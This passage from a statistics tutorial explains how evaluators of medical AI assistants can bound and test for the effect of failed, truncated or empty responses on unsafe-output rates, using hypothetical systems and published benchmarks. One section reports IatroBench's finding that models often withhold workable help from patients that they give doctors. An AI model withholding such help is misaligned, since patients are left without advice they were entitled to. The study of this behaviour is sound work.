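| Right decision, per task | 83.46% | 85.29% | 85.60% |
| Right decision on both tasks of a matched pair | 70.12% | 72.95% | 73.45% |
| Right decision and acceptable content, per task | 32.57% | 33.28% | 34.71% |
| Acceptable content on all six tasks of a group | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For single tasks, the range is 2.14 points wide, which equals the share of responses that were truncated. Truncation affected 168 of the 4,320 pairs, or 3.9%, but the range for pairs is only 3.33 points wide, because 24 of the affected pairs would have failed anyway due to a wrong answer. For groups of six, truncation affected one group in ten but made no difference, since every group already contained a rejected response. A medical evaluation that counts a conversation as unsafe if any turn is unsafe would work similarly, because a failed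 turn adds no uncertainty when another turn is already known to be unsafe.

The bounds also show that truncation cannot explain why the model made the right decision far more often than it gave acceptable content. Even if every truncated response had been perfect, only 34.71% of responses would have been fully correct.

Leaving out the truncated responses puts the score for decisions close to the top of its range. That would be reasonable if truncated tasks were like the rest, but 149 of the 185 were in the largest of three task sizes, and Li and colleagues warn against treating the complete responses as an unbiased substitute. They raised the token limit in stages, from 2,048 to 3,072 to 6,144, to recover incomplete responses. The tasks that needed the highest limit may well have been harder, so the limit may not be a valid instrumental variable.

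In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to predict how 430 real people had answered survey questions. They tested whether a richer description of each person reduced the prediction error, scored from 0 to 1. When a model gave no valid answer, they assumed an error of 0 under one description and 1 under the other, then reversed the assumption, to get the lowest and highest possible difference in error. They also resampled the people 500 times and took the 2.5th percentile of the lowest differences and the 97.5th percentile of the highest.

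The bounds excluded zero in 256 of 270 comparisons, so the missing answers could not have reversed the direction of the difference in that sample. However, these bounds do not include sampling error, so they can exclude zero even when the difference is tiny. When Chidichimo and colleagues added sampling error, the bounds still excluded zero in 102 comparisons. They had found 117 differences in their main analysis, which used only questions with valid answers under both descriptions. Dropping the assumption about missing answers therefore removed 15 of them.

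One of the weakened findings is that giving Mistral a person's survey history and a summary of their self-description made its predictions worse. In one of two runs, the bounds put the increase in error between 0.008 and 0.019. Including sampling error widened the range to −0.005 to 0.032, so the error may have risen or fallen. The bounds were narrow enough to be useful because the models left few questions unanswered.

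### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Critics usually complain that worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful. Ghanem and colleagues, who propose a different correction for missing outcomes, acknowledge that the bounds of Manski (1989) and of Horowitz and Manski (2000) need minimal assumptions but call them "typically wide in practice". For example, a hospital with a limit of 10% cannot tell whether system A meets it if the bounds on the system's unsafe rate are 3.5% and 33.5%.

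Manski anticipated this complaint, writing that the conventional wisdom of the time held bounds to be "hard to estimate and rarely informative". He replied that the worst-case bound is easy to estimate, and that a range of 20% to 59% is informative about homeless men when the researchers have assumed nothing about the men they lost track of. *Bounds Estimation*, a textbook chapter on his approach, summarises his view as a preference for a range of estimates over "precisely estimated nonsense". On this view, a wide range is a finding, because its width shows how much any more precise answer would depend on assumptions.

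Manski is right about what the data can support, because the bounds are sharp, meaning that the data alone cannot justify a narrower range. An evaluator who reports 5% because a 30-point range seems too wide has no additional evidence for that figure. The complaint about width also applies mainly when failure rates are high. Epstein's benchmark lacked scores for 38 of 7,952 requests, so the same method would give a range about half a percentage point wide. For DrugClaw's graph mode, where one judge gave no readable verdict on 47% of the answers, the range would be 47 points wide.

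Even a wide range can be enough for some decisions. If the maximum acceptable unsafe rate is 2%, System A exceeds it whatever its failed responses contained, because the lower confidence limit is 2.5%.

But the bounds don't show that some values in the range are much less believable than others. p would reach 23.5% only if all 200 unread texts were dangerous, although only one in twenty readable responses is. Few clinicians would take that possibility as seriously as a rate of 6%, and evaluators need intermediate assumptions to express the difference. They can also collect more data. In *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) follow up a sample of the missing cases and apply worst-case bounds only to the outcomes still missing.

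## Sensitivity analysis between the worst cases

*AMEL* works out both worst cases for its unreadable responses and calls neither plausible, because each assumes that all of those responses would have shifted the result in the same direction. A *sensitivity analysis* covers the cases in between. The evaluators assume, for example, that failed responses are somewhat more dangerous than readable ones, calculate p, and repeat the calculation with other assumptions to see when their conclusion changes.

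### The harm odds ratio

A *pattern-mixture model* divides responses into failed and non-failed groups and gives each group its own unsafe rate. The equation p = (1 − f)θ₁ + fθ₀ already has this form. To use it, evaluators need an assumption that links the hidden rate θ₀ to the readable-only rate θ₁.

Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, link the two rates through their odds. The odds of harm are the unsafe share divided by the safe share, so an unsafe rate of 5% means odds of 5/95, or 0.053. The *harm odds ratio* δ, which Higgins and his co-authors call the informative missingness odds ratio, compares the odds in the two groups:

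odds(θ₀) = δ × odds(θ₁)

Solving for the hidden rate gives

θ₀ = δθ₁ / (1 − θ₁ + δθ₁)

If δ is 2 for system A, the odds of harm among its failed responses are 2 × 0.053 = 0.105. That corresponds to a hidden rate of 0.105/1.105, or 9.5%, and p is 0.035 + 0.3 × 0.095 = 6.4%. Other values of δ give these results:

| δ | Hidden rate θ₀ | Unsafe rate p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 4.3% |
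| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 20.8% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 34.5% | 13.8% |
| ∞ | 100% | 33.5% |

The first and last rows are the worst-case bounds, and δ = 1 gives the same answer as deleting the failures. An odds ratio can never produce an impossible rate, whereas multiplying the 5% itself by 25 would give a hidden rate of 125%.

### The tipping point

Many evaluators would struggle to say whether δ is nearer 2 or 5. They may not need to, if they only want to know whether system A stays within a hospital's 10% limit. The *tipping point* is the value of θ₀ or δ at which the answer changes. For a limit τ, it is

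θ₀* = (τ − (1 − f)θ₁) / f

For system A this is (0.10 − 0.035)/0.3 = 21.7%, or 65 harmful responses among the 300 failures. The odds are 0.277, about 5.3 times the odds among readable responses. Ignoring sampling error, system A therefore meets the limit if δ is below 5.3. For the upper end of a 95% interval to stay below 10% as well, δ can be no higher than about 3.

Whether a δ of 5.3 is believable depends on what the evaluators know about the failures. They know that 100 of the failed responses were empty, so all 65 harmful ones would have to be among the 200 with text. Those 200 would then have a harmful rate of 32.5% and a δ of about 9.

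The type of request explains part of that figure. Of the 200 failed responses that contained text, half answered emergency requests and half answered routine ones. Among readable responses, 23% of those answering emergency requests and 2% of those answering routine requests were unsafe. If the failed responses were unsafe at the same rates, 25 of them would be unsafe. For 65 to be unsafe, the odds of an unsafe response would have to be about 4.4 times as high among failed responses as among readable responses to the same type of request. About 57% of the failed emergency responses and 8% of the failed routine responses would then be unsafe.

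Clinicians can discuss whether 57% is plausible. One who expects long dosing instructions to be both the most dangerous answers and the first to hit the token limit might accept it, while one who has noticed that cut-off answers usually stop before they reach a dose would find it far too high. The tipping point doesn't settle the disagreement, but it narrows it to one question about emergency answers.

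### Different kinds of failure

A missing bracket and a token limit probably have different connections with harm, so there is little reason to give them the same δ. Evaluators can assign a value δₖ to each kind of failure k, work out the hidden rate θ₀ₖ for each, and add up the results:

p = (1 − f)θ₁ + Σ fₖθ₀ₖ

where fₖ is the share of all requests that fail in that way. For system A, the evaluators might reason as follows:

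| Kind of failure | Responses | δ | Reason | Expected harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 100 | 0 | No advice | 0 |
| Malformed | 80 | 1 | Formatting error unrelated to content | 4 |
| Cut off | 120 | 5 | Complicated cases need long answers | 25 |

Adding the 35 readable unsafe responses gives 64 out of 1,000, or 6.4%, compared with 9.8% from applying the same δ of 5 to all 300 failures. If the evaluators are confident about the first two rows, system A exceeds the 10% limit only if more than 61 of the 120 cut-off responses are unsafe, which would require a δ of almost 20.

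Higgins and his co-authors did something similar with 17 trials of haloperidol, an antipsychotic, in patients with schizophrenia. They counted patients who left because the drug wasn't working as not improved, and those who left because they had responded well as improved. They assumed the placebo group's improvement rate for patients who left because of side effects or withdrew their consent, and the rate observed in the patient's own group for those who lost contact. Under these assumptions, patients on haloperidol were 1.79 times as likely to improve as patients on placebo (95% interval 1.44 to 2.21), compared with 1.57 times (1.28 to 1.92) when Higgins and colleagues left out everyone with a missing outcome.

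They recommend this approach for the main analysis and admit that it takes subjective judgement. Ideally, analysts should sort the reasons into categories before they see the data. If an evaluator sets δ for cut-off responses after seeing that a value of 5 keeps the system under the limit, the analysis is a weak test of whether the system is under the limit.

### Selection models

Pattern-mixture models start from failure and state how common harm is in each group. A *selection model* starts from harm and states how likely safe and unsafe responses are to fail. With Y = 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, a simple version is

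log[P(fail | Y) / (1 − P(fail | Y))] = β₀ + β₁Y

If β₁ is above zero, unsafe responses fail more often than safe ones. This description may be more natural when a provider's filter blanks dangerous answers, because the unsafe content comes first and causes the failure.

Bayes' rule converts one description into the other. The textbook section *3.8 Nonignorable missing data* shows this with blood pressure, which researchers did not measure for 12.2% of people. A pressure of 100 occurs in 1.5% of the measured group and is assumed to occur in 5.8% of the unmeasured group. Someone with a pressure of 100 therefore has a 35% chance of being in the unmeasured group.

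For a yes/no label, β₁ is simply the logarithm of δ. Suppose 60 of system A's failures are unsafe, so that 63% of its unsafe responses fail and 27% of its safe ones do. The odds of failing are 60/35 = 1.71 for unsafe responses and 240/665 = 0.36 for safe ones, a ratio of 4.75. Equivalently, 20% of failed responses are unsafe, compared with 5% of the others, which gives odds of 0.25 and 0.053 and the same ratio. Evaluators can therefore estimate either how much failure raises the odds that a response is unsafe or how much higher the odds of failure are for unsafe responses, then check whether they find both comparisons plausible.

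The data for system A can't determine β₁ in a selection model. The evaluators know that 66.5% of responses are readable and safe, 3.5% are readable and unsafe, and 30% failed. These shares add up to 100%, so they provide only two independent numbers, while the model has three unknowns, p, β₀ and β₁. For any value of β₁, some p and β₀ will reproduce the three shares exactly.

With more data, a selection model may produce an estimate of β₁, but only because the analyst has also assumed a mathematical form, for instance for how harm increases with the complexity of a request. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that a good fit cannot confirm such a model. Their argument has four steps:

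1. Fit any model in which data are missing not at random.
2. Rewrite it as a pattern-mixture model. One part now describes the observed data and how often data go missing, and another describes the missing values.
3. Replace the part about the missing values with the one that missing at random would imply.
4. Compare the fit. It is identical, because the replaced part never made a prediction about anything observed.

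The earlier versions of system A, with 60 and 15 harmful failures, are such a pair. A statistical test may favour a missing-not-at-random model over a missing-at-random one, but Molenberghs and colleagues point out that this result depends on the chosen family of models being right.

Selection models are more useful in simulations, where researchers specify the missingness mechanism themselves. To simulate data missing not at random, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* masks incorrect answers. If a safety evaluation similarly lost only unsafe responses, δ would be infinite and system A's unsafe rate would be 33.5%.

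### Asking clinicians about δ

A table of δ values doesn't show which values are more likely. Evaluators can add that information with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what people with relevant knowledge believe about δ before anyone reads the failed responses.

Mason, Gomes and colleagues (2017), in *Development of a practical approach to expert elicitation for randomised controlled trials*, built a tool for collecting such beliefs. They used it in IMPROVE, a trial of treatments for a ruptured abdominal aortic aneurysm (a burst in the body's main artery). The trial compared open surgery with a strategy of less invasive repair from inside the artery where possible. Three months later, 21% of surviving patients had not returned a quality-of-life questionnaire. The researchers asked 46 surgeons, nurses and trial coordinators what those patients' scores would have been, and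 26 replied.

The web tool showed experts the score of "Alfred", a typical patient who had open surgery and returned the questionnaire. Each expert then estimated scores for "Bill", a similar patient who had not returned it, and "Chris", who had the less invasive treatment and had not returned it either. They moved sliders to set the most likely score and to widen or narrow a curve that showed how unsure they were. In a pilot, four experts took about 20 minutes on average.

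The experts thought, on average, that the missing patients were doing worse, but they were very uncertain. When the analysis assumed that data were missing at random, the less invasive strategy improved quality of life by 0.062 points on a scale where 1 is perfect health, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.130. When the analysis included the experts' beliefs, the estimate rose only slightly, to 0.076, but the interval became almost twice as wide, from −0.054 to 0.198.

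Evaluators of a medical assistant could ask clinicians a similar question: "Five in 100 readable answers were unsafe. How many in 100 failed answers with text would you expect to be unsafe?" Suppose the clinicians settle on 10 and are almost sure the number is between 3 and 30. Dividing the odds for failed answers by the odds for readable ones gives a δ of 2.1, with limits of 0.6 and 8.1. Mavridis and White (2019), in *Dealing with missing outcome data in meta‐analysis*, do the same conversion for a trial group in which 40 patients recovered, 20 did not and 40 are missing. If an expert believes that 10 of the missing patients recovered, the odds of recovery are 10/30 for missing patients and 40/20 for the rest, a ratio of 1/6.

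A bell-shaped curve for log δ that has its centre at δ = 2 and 95% of its area between 0.5 and 8 roughly matches the clinicians' answers. The evaluators can then carry it through to p:

1. Draw a value of δ from the curve.
2. Draw plausible values for the readable-only rate and the failure rate, to allow for sampling error.
3. Calculate the hidden rate for the 200 failures with text, and then p.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of p.

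The median for system A is about 5.4%, and the interval is roughly 3.5% to 10%. The probability that p exceeds the hospital's limit is between 2% and 3%, but it depends heavily on how sure the clinicians are about δ. If they kept the same central value but gave a range of 0.2 to 20, the probability would rise to about 11%.

Mason and colleagues prefer a prior to a tipping point partly because a tipping-point analysis treats each value of δ as known, and because experts often judge whether a value is plausible after seeing the preliminary results. But a prior depends on what the experts know, and the IMPROVE experts had treated or followed the trial's patients. A kidney specialist may know nothing about where a particular assistant's answers get cut off, and should probably see some readable answers and the evaluators' failure counts before giving a prior.

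A small panel can still change a result. In *What impact do assumptions about missing data have on conclusions?*, a study of a colorectal cancer registry, six experts described what they thought the missing values were. The results were broadly similar to those obtained by assuming the data were missing at random, but the estimated effects of the two most advanced cancer stages fell outside their original 95% intervals.

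### A published example: MIRROR

Sensitivity analyses of this kind are still unusual in language-model evaluation. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) reports one for a benchmark that tests whether models act sensibly on what they know about their own weaknesses. The benchmark covers eight non-medical areas, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social reasoning, and its outcome is a wrong answer rather than harm.

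In the experiment that matters here, 16 models worked on two-part tasks. They could answer by themselves, use a tool or defer. Wang counted how often a model went ahead alone in one of its weak areas and got the answer wrong. He compared a condition in which the model decided for itself with one in which an outside program enforced restrictions based on the model's earlier scores. About 28% of the task components had no outcome because the request to the model's provider failed. Wang found that failures were related to recorded features of the requests, and therefore recalculated his main result in several ways:

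| Treatment of missing outcomes | Error rate, model decides | Error rate, program decides | Mean reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 64.5% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Counted as errors | 70.6% | 34.9% | 55.5% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 64.6% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| "Moderate" bound for missing not at random (α = 0.5) | Not reported | Not reported | 12.3% to 77.8% |

The reductions are presumably averages of each model's own reduction, since the two error rates in the first row would give a reduction of 70.7%. *MIRROR*'s discussion of limitations has slightly different figures for the first three rows (73.5%, 55.9% and 73.5%).

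Weighting left the reduction unchanged, which shows only that the recorded features made no difference to it. The bound in the last row is more informative because it allows failure to depend on the outcome itself. Under that bound, the outside program still prevents errors, but possibly only an eighth of them instead of almost three quarters.

The 12.3% is hard to interpret because the appendix that reports it doesn't define α. It could be the share of missing outcomes that Wang allowed to be unfavourable, or a limit on how far the error rate among missing outcomes could differ from the rest, which is a very different assumption. As a rough check, suppose 28% of outcomes were missing in both conditions. Using the average error rates, assuming the worst about every missing outcome would give a reduction of about 10%, and assuming the best would give about 82%. The "moderate" bound is hardly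 narrower than that. Readers can judge a δ of 2 because its meaning is fixed, and evaluators who use another parameter need to define it just as precisely.

### Borrowing information from an automatic score

Evaluators can sometimes replace part of the guesswork about δ with another measurement. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, were interested in customers who don't leave a rating after talking to a service agent. The company still has the transcript, and a language model can read it and estimate how satisfied the customer was. They call such a measurement a *weak shadow variable* if it meets an exclusion condition. Written F for the measurement, Y for the true outcome and X for other recorded information, the condition is

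P(F | Y, X, failed) = P(F | Y, X, readable)

The measurement may be inaccurate, as long as it is inaccurate in the same way for failed and readable cases. Suppose a simple program flags text that looks dangerous. Among system A's readable responses, it flags 28 of the 35 unsafe ones (80%) and 133 of the 665 safe ones (20%). It also flags 64 of the 200 failed responses that contain text. If h is the share of those 200 that are harmful, and the program's error rates are the same as before, then

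0.8h + 0.2(1 − h) = 64/200 = 0.32

so h is 20%. That means 40 harmful failures and an unsafe rate of 7.5%. Nobody had to choose a δ.

The calculation gives a single answer because the label has two values and the program flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones. If it flagged both equally often, h would drop out of the equation and the evaluators would have only the worst-case bounds. With a five-point rating, a yes/no flag normally narrows the range but doesn't reduce it to a single value. In experiments that combined real customer-service dialogues with simulated data, Chen and colleagues got ranges about 89% narrower than those without the extra measurement. Sampling error can still be large. The 80% for system A comes from only 35 responses and could easily be 64% or 90%, which would make p 9.0% or 6.9%.

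No test on the readable data can establish the exclusion condition, because it concerns the true labels of the failed responses. Small departures from it matter:

| How often the program flags failed text | Harmful among the 200 | Unsafe rate p |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of unsafe, 20% of safe | 40 | 7.5% |
| 60% of unsafe, 20% of safe | 60 | 9.5% |
| 80% of unsafe, 30% of safe | 8 | 4.3% |

Chen and colleagues handle such departures with a parameter ρ, which limits how much the odds of being missing can vary with F among cases with the same outcome and recorded features. At ρ = 0 the condition holds exactly, and the range of possible answers widens as ρ grows.

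An automatic score of raw text could plausibly meet the condition for the 80 malformed responses, because their advice is complete and a missing bracket should not affect a program that searches ordinary prose for dangerous doses. Stripping the formatting from all responses first would prevent it from affecting the score.

It is more doubtful that the program's 80% detection rate carries over to cut-off responses. If harm is judged by what the full answer would have said, the program may miss a dangerous dose that the response was cut off before stating, and the rate will not carry over. If harm is judged only by the delivered text, the program and a clinician at least read the same words. But cut-off responses are all about as long as the limit allows, so a program that is more likely to flag long texts would flag them more often than shorter, readable ones. Evaluators can't fully correct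 for length if few readable responses are that long.

The method cannot be used on the 100 empty responses, but they contain no advice, so their label for p is already known. Scoring the request instead of the response would tend to violate the condition, because a complicated request can make failure more likely regardless of what the answer contains. Unreadable verdicts from a judge raise a similar problem, because whatever caused the judge to fail may also affect a second language model.

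Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off between *relevance*, how informative the measurement is about the outcome, and *exclusion*. Including the patient's history in the scoring prompt might predict harm better, but it could weaken exclusion because the score may also reflect the complexity that caused the failure. For system A, asking whether the text recommends a dangerous action is safer than asking whether the answer seems adequate, because an answer that stops mid-sentence will seem inadequate even if its advice is harmless.

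### Is any range for δ arbitrary?

A sceptic could say that evaluators who don't know δ shouldn't choose a range for it, because they could end the range at 2 to get a low unsafe rate or extend it to 20 to get a high one.

This criticism is fair when a range is given without reasons, but evaluators can't avoid it by deleting the failures or giving them all the same label, because either choice fixes δ at a single value, usually with less justification than a range from 0.5 to 8.

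Conventions offer some protection against a self-serving choice of ratios. Higgins and colleagues illustrate their method with ratios of 2 and ½, suggest that experts in the field select the values, and plot ratios as high as 5. *Ovulation triggers in unassisted reproduction, an old question still unanswered*, a recent review of fertility trials, follows their strategy. The odds ratio for pregnancy with the treatment was 1.23, with a 95% interval of 0.91 to 1.66, which includes 1 (no effect). Assuming a ratio of 2 in the treatment group and 0.5 in the control group raised the estimate to 1.47, with an interval of 1.27 to 1.69, which excludes 1. The opposite assumption lowered the estimate to 1.04. Authors should publish every combination, because one who reported only the first of these two could have claimed a benefit.

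A range of δ borrowed from clinical trials may also be too narrow for a safety evaluation. Among system A's readable responses, the odds of harm are almost 15 times as high for emergencies as for routine requests. If one recorded feature can make that much difference, evaluators who stop the range at 2 are assuming that everything unrecorded matters very little. They can use such observed ratios to judge how large δ might reasonably be, though an unrecorded cause could have a weaker or stronger effect than any recorded one.

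Mason, Grieve and colleagues (2020) recommend in *A framework for extending trial design to facilitate missing data sensitivity analyses* that trialists plan sensitivity analyses when they design the trial. An evaluation team could likewise choose its range of δ when it designs the evaluation, and publish the tipping point so that readers who disagree with the range can apply their own. If the tipping point falls inside the range, as a δ of 5.3 would for the ranges many people would choose, the team has good reason to read some of the failed responses before it announces a result.

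## Comparing systems or groups that fail at different rates

A hospital choosing between two assistants wants to know how their unsafe-output rates differ. A rule for handling failed responses that gives a cautious estimate for one assistant may not give a cautious estimate of that difference. Suppose evaluators also send 1,000 requests to a second hypothetical assistant, system B. It fails on only 50 of them, and 57 of its 950 readable responses are unsafe.

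| How the failures count | System A | System B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 5.0% | 6.0% | −1.0 points |
| All safe | 3.5% | 5.7% | −2.2 points |
| All unsafe | 33.5% | 10.7% | +22.8 points |
| A's safe, B's unsafe | 3.5% | 10.7% | −7.2 points |
| A's unsafe, B's safe | 33.5% | 5.7% | +27.8 points |

System A looks a little safer if evaluators exclude failures or count them as safe, but far more dangerous if they count them as unsafe. Both differences (−2.2 and +22.8) would be statistically significant in a standard test, so two teams could publish opposite conclusions from the same responses. The "No" rule for unreadable verdicts similarly changed the ranking in DrugAudit.

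Counting failed responses as unsafe is cautious when a hospital is judging system A alone, but in a comparison it adds 30 percentage points to A's unsafe rate and only 5 to B's. A hospital that replaced A with B because of that result might be switching to the more dangerous assistant. A cautious test of the claim that B is safer would count B's failures as unsafe and A's as safe, and A then has the lower unsafe rate.

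Giving every failed response the same value can distort a comparison of two systems' unsafe-output rates when the systems fail at different rates. If both failed on 5% of requests, this would add the same amount to both unsafe-output rates and not change the difference between them.

### Bounds on a difference

Writing the equation for p once for each system and subtracting gives

p_A − p_B = [(1 − f_A)θ₁A + f_Aθ₀A] − [(1 − f_B)θ₁B + f_Bθ₀B]

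With the numbers above, this is

p_A − p_B = −0.022 + 0.30θ₀A − 0.05θ₀B

The difference is lowest, at −7.2 points, when none of A's failures are unsafe and all of B's are. It is highest, at +27.8 points, in the opposite case. The range is 35 points wide, the sum of the two failure rates, because A's failures can move the difference by 30 points, B's can move it by another 5, and the data don't show how the two hidden rates are related. A comparison is therefore always at least as uncertain as either rate alone. If two assistants each lose 5% of their responses, the range is 10 points wide, which is enough to hide a large difference between two mostly safe products.

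If the two systems received separate sets of requests, sampling error widens the interval to about −9.1 to +30.5 points. Sending both systems the same requests usually reduces the sampling error, but it doesn't narrow the 35-point range, because on a request where both fail, A's response could be harmful and B's harmless, or the other way round.

Facts about the failures can narrow this range, as they did for a single rate. System A's 100 empty responses contained no advice, which lowers the top of the range to +17.8 points. The range still includes zero, so the evaluators can't say which system gives harmful advice more often.

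### A hidden rate for each system

A sensitivity analysis comparing two systems needs a hidden rate for each, and evaluators can lay out the combinations in a grid. Each cell below shows A's unsafe rate minus B's, in percentage points, so a negative number means A is safer.

| Unsafe share of A's failures | B's failures: 0% unsafe | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2.2 | −2.7 | −4.7 | −7.2 |
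| 5% | −0.7 | −1.2 | −3.2 | −5.7 |
| 10% | +0.8 | +0.3 | −1.7 | −4.2 |
| 20% | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.3 | −1.2 |
| 30% | +6.8 | +6.3 | +4.3 | +1.8 |
| 100% | +27.8 | +27.3 | +25.3 | +22.8 |

The tipping point is now a line through the grid:

θ₀A = 0.073 + θ₀B / 6

However many of B's failures are unsafe, A is safer if fewer than 22 of its own 300 failures are unsafe, and B is safer if more than 72 of A's are. Between those numbers, the answer depends on how many of each system's failures are unsafe. Sampling error adds roughly two points in either direction where the systems are about equally safe, so evaluators could mark three regions: A safer, B safer, and too close to call.

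If both assistants fail for similar reasons, the cells where their hidden rates are close are more believable than the others. The two systems tie when 8.8% of the failures in each are unsafe. Expressed as a harm odds ratio δ common to both systems, they tie at about 1.9. System A's tipping point for the hospital's 10% limit was a δ of 5.3, so the evaluators could be fairly confident that A meets the limit without knowing whether it is safer than B. Similarly, the weighted estimate for A is 6.0%, which is below the limit but equal to B's rate if B's failures are unsafe as often as its readable responses.

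The assumption that failed responses from systems A and B are unsafe at similar rates needs its own justification. A's failures might be mostly long emergency answers that hit the token limit, and B's mostly short answers with a missing bracket.

### IatroBench: missing answers in one group only

The same arithmetic applies when evaluators compare how one assistant treats two groups of users. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether language models give patients less help than doctors with the same medical problem. In one scenario, a patient whose psychiatrist has retired has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and asks how to reduce the dose safely. In the matching scenario, a psychiatrist asks about a patient in that position. The benchmark has 60 scenarios, 44 of which form 22 such pairs, and six models answered each scenario ten times.

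Each response gets an omission score from 0, for an answer that gives the user a workable way forward, to 4, for one that doesn't engage with the problem at all. Gringras subtracts the doctor's score from the patient's, so a positive gap means the response to the patient omitted more. The gap can't be attributed to the doctor's credentials alone, because the two versions also differ in wording and in at least one clinical detail. Five of the six models had a positive gap, and the average was +0.38. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, assigned these scores. A different judge, scoring a different sample of responses, found a smaller average gap of +0.22.

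The sixth model, GPT-5.2, returned no text for 73 of the 220 doctor requests (33.2%) and for none of the 220 patient requests. Its gap comes from a smaller scored set with 18 empty outputs, 17 of them in the doctor versions:

| Empty outputs | Patient score | Doctor score | Gap | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 4 | 1.09 | 1.61 | −0.52 | 20 |
| Left out | 0.94 | 0.53 | +0.41 | 17 |

So whether GPT-5.2 appears to treat doctors or patients worse depends on the rule for empty outputs. Both figures can be right, but for different questions. For what users received, −0.52 fairly describes GPT-5.2 under the settings of this test, because an empty output did omit everything the doctor needed and its score of 4 is an observation. For whether the model holds back from patients what it would tell a doctor, +0.41 is right only if the missing answers to doctors would have been about as complete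 as the ones that arrived.

Gringras registered the exclusion in advance, so it wasn't chosen for its result, but the missing answers may still differ from the scored ones. The published scores are detailed enough to calculate worst-case bounds for this second question. If all 17 missing doctor answers had earned a 0, the gap would be about +0.64. If they had all earned a 4, and the one missing patient answer a 0, it would be about −0.56, so the scored data can't show which group GPT-5.2 would have helped more.

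The failures were also concentrated in certain cases. In the main run, GPT-5.2 returned nothing for all ten doctor requests about access to hormone therapy and for nine of the ten about rationing insulin, while 11 of the 22 pairs had no empty outputs. Gringras judged the one insulin answer the model returned to be clinically excellent, but that is weak evidence about the nine it failed to return.

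Gringras's *IatroBench* has changed its explanation for the empty outputs. An earlier version stated as fact that a content filter had deleted the doctors' answers because they were dense with drug names and doses. As evidence, it noted that no answers were missing in scenarios with little drug vocabulary. The current version withdraws the claim about the filter. It reports that 85 of the 86 empty outputs in the main run had used the full allowance of 2,048 tokens, and that no GPT-5.2 response with text reached that limit. The study's own software had applied the "content-filtered" label to any response with no text and more than 100 output tokens. Gringras did not record the provider's stated reason for ending each response, so he draws no conclusion about the cause.

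The token limit looks like the better explanation. A filter that reacted to drug names should also have caught some shorter answers, whereas a model that reasons at length before writing would produce exactly this pattern. The explanation affects any estimate of the missing scores. A filter like the one in the earlier version would have removed the most detailed answers, which would have had low omission scores. If the model ran out of tokens while reasoning, there was no finished answer to score.

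An evaluation that counted only harmful advice could have missed the problem, because GPT-5.2 scored lowest of the six models for harmful statements, at 0.09 out of 3.

### When the missing responses can't change the finding

Failure rates can differ between groups in a less obvious way. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) asked three language models to recommend five New York apartments from 120 real listings to each of 150 fictional renters. Each request came in four versions with the same listings: one with no identity cue, two signed with names meant to suggest a white or a Black renter, and one that mentioned a housing voucher.

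The cues had no significant effect in 47 of 48 planned comparisons. But 209 of the 6,840 calls returned nothing usable, and for one model, gpt-5.6-luna, the failure rate varied with the cue. It failed on 4.74% of requests without a cue and on 2.37% of those signed with a name from the Black-sounding list, a spread that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007).

Lo filled in every missing result with the value that would most increase the difference between two versions, and then with the value that would most reduce it. One outcome was how much more the recommended apartments cost per month than the best matches for the renter's stated priorities. The widest range for the difference between versions was −$120 to +$140, around an observed difference of $5. For the share of recommendations that a rival listing beat on the renter's criteria, the ranges were 7 to 9 percentage points wide, close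 to the sum of the two failure rates, as the formula for a difference predicts.

All the ranges include zero, and Lo concludes that the missing responses did not create the finding of no difference. The finding holds up because the ranges are also narrow. Including zero is not enough, because if half the responses had gone missing, the ranges would have been much wider and would have included zero even more easily. Within this sample, the missing responses can't hide a gap of more than about $140 a month, which is small beside the roughly $700 a month by which the models overspent for renters who had put rent first.

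Chance is the larger source of doubt. Lo estimates that the study would probably have detected a difference above $350 a month but not one of $50.

### Requests that both systems answered

Evaluators who sent the same requests to both systems can also compare them only where both gave a readable response. Suppose systems A and B received the same 1,000 requests, with these results:

| | Requests | Unsafe from A | Unsafe from B |
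|---|---|---|---|
| Both readable | 690 | 34 (4.9%) | 28 (4.1%) |
| Only A readable | 10 | 1 | Unknown |
| Only B readable | 260 | Unknown | 29 (11.2%) |
| Neither readable | 40 | Unknown | Unknown |

System B had a higher readable-only rate than System A, 6.0% against 5.0%, but a lower rate on the shared requests. B's readable-only rate was higher because it included 260 requests that A had failed on, and B gave dangerous answers to those far more often than to the shared requests. The difference on the shared requests is only six responses, which could easily be chance, but A no longer has its one-point advantage.

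*Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) developed the theory behind this kind of comparison. It showed that when studies adjust for something that happens after treatment begins, the usual adjustments do not estimate an effect of the treatment. Its solution is to sort people into groups, called *principal strata*, by what would happen to them under each treatment.

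Researchers studying how a feeding tube affects a patient's later condition, for example, can measure that condition only if the patient is alive. *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry* divides patients into those who would survive with or without the tube, those who would survive only with it, those who would survive only without it, and those who would die either way. Only patients in the first group have two outcomes to compare. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, discusses the same difficulty for a drug trial that measures quality of life and in which some patients die.

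The table of requests has the same four groups, with a readable response in place of survival. *Hard, harder, hardest* explains that comparisons within a stratum are fair because the treatment does not change which stratum a person belongs to. Membership therefore works like a characteristic the person had before the trial began.

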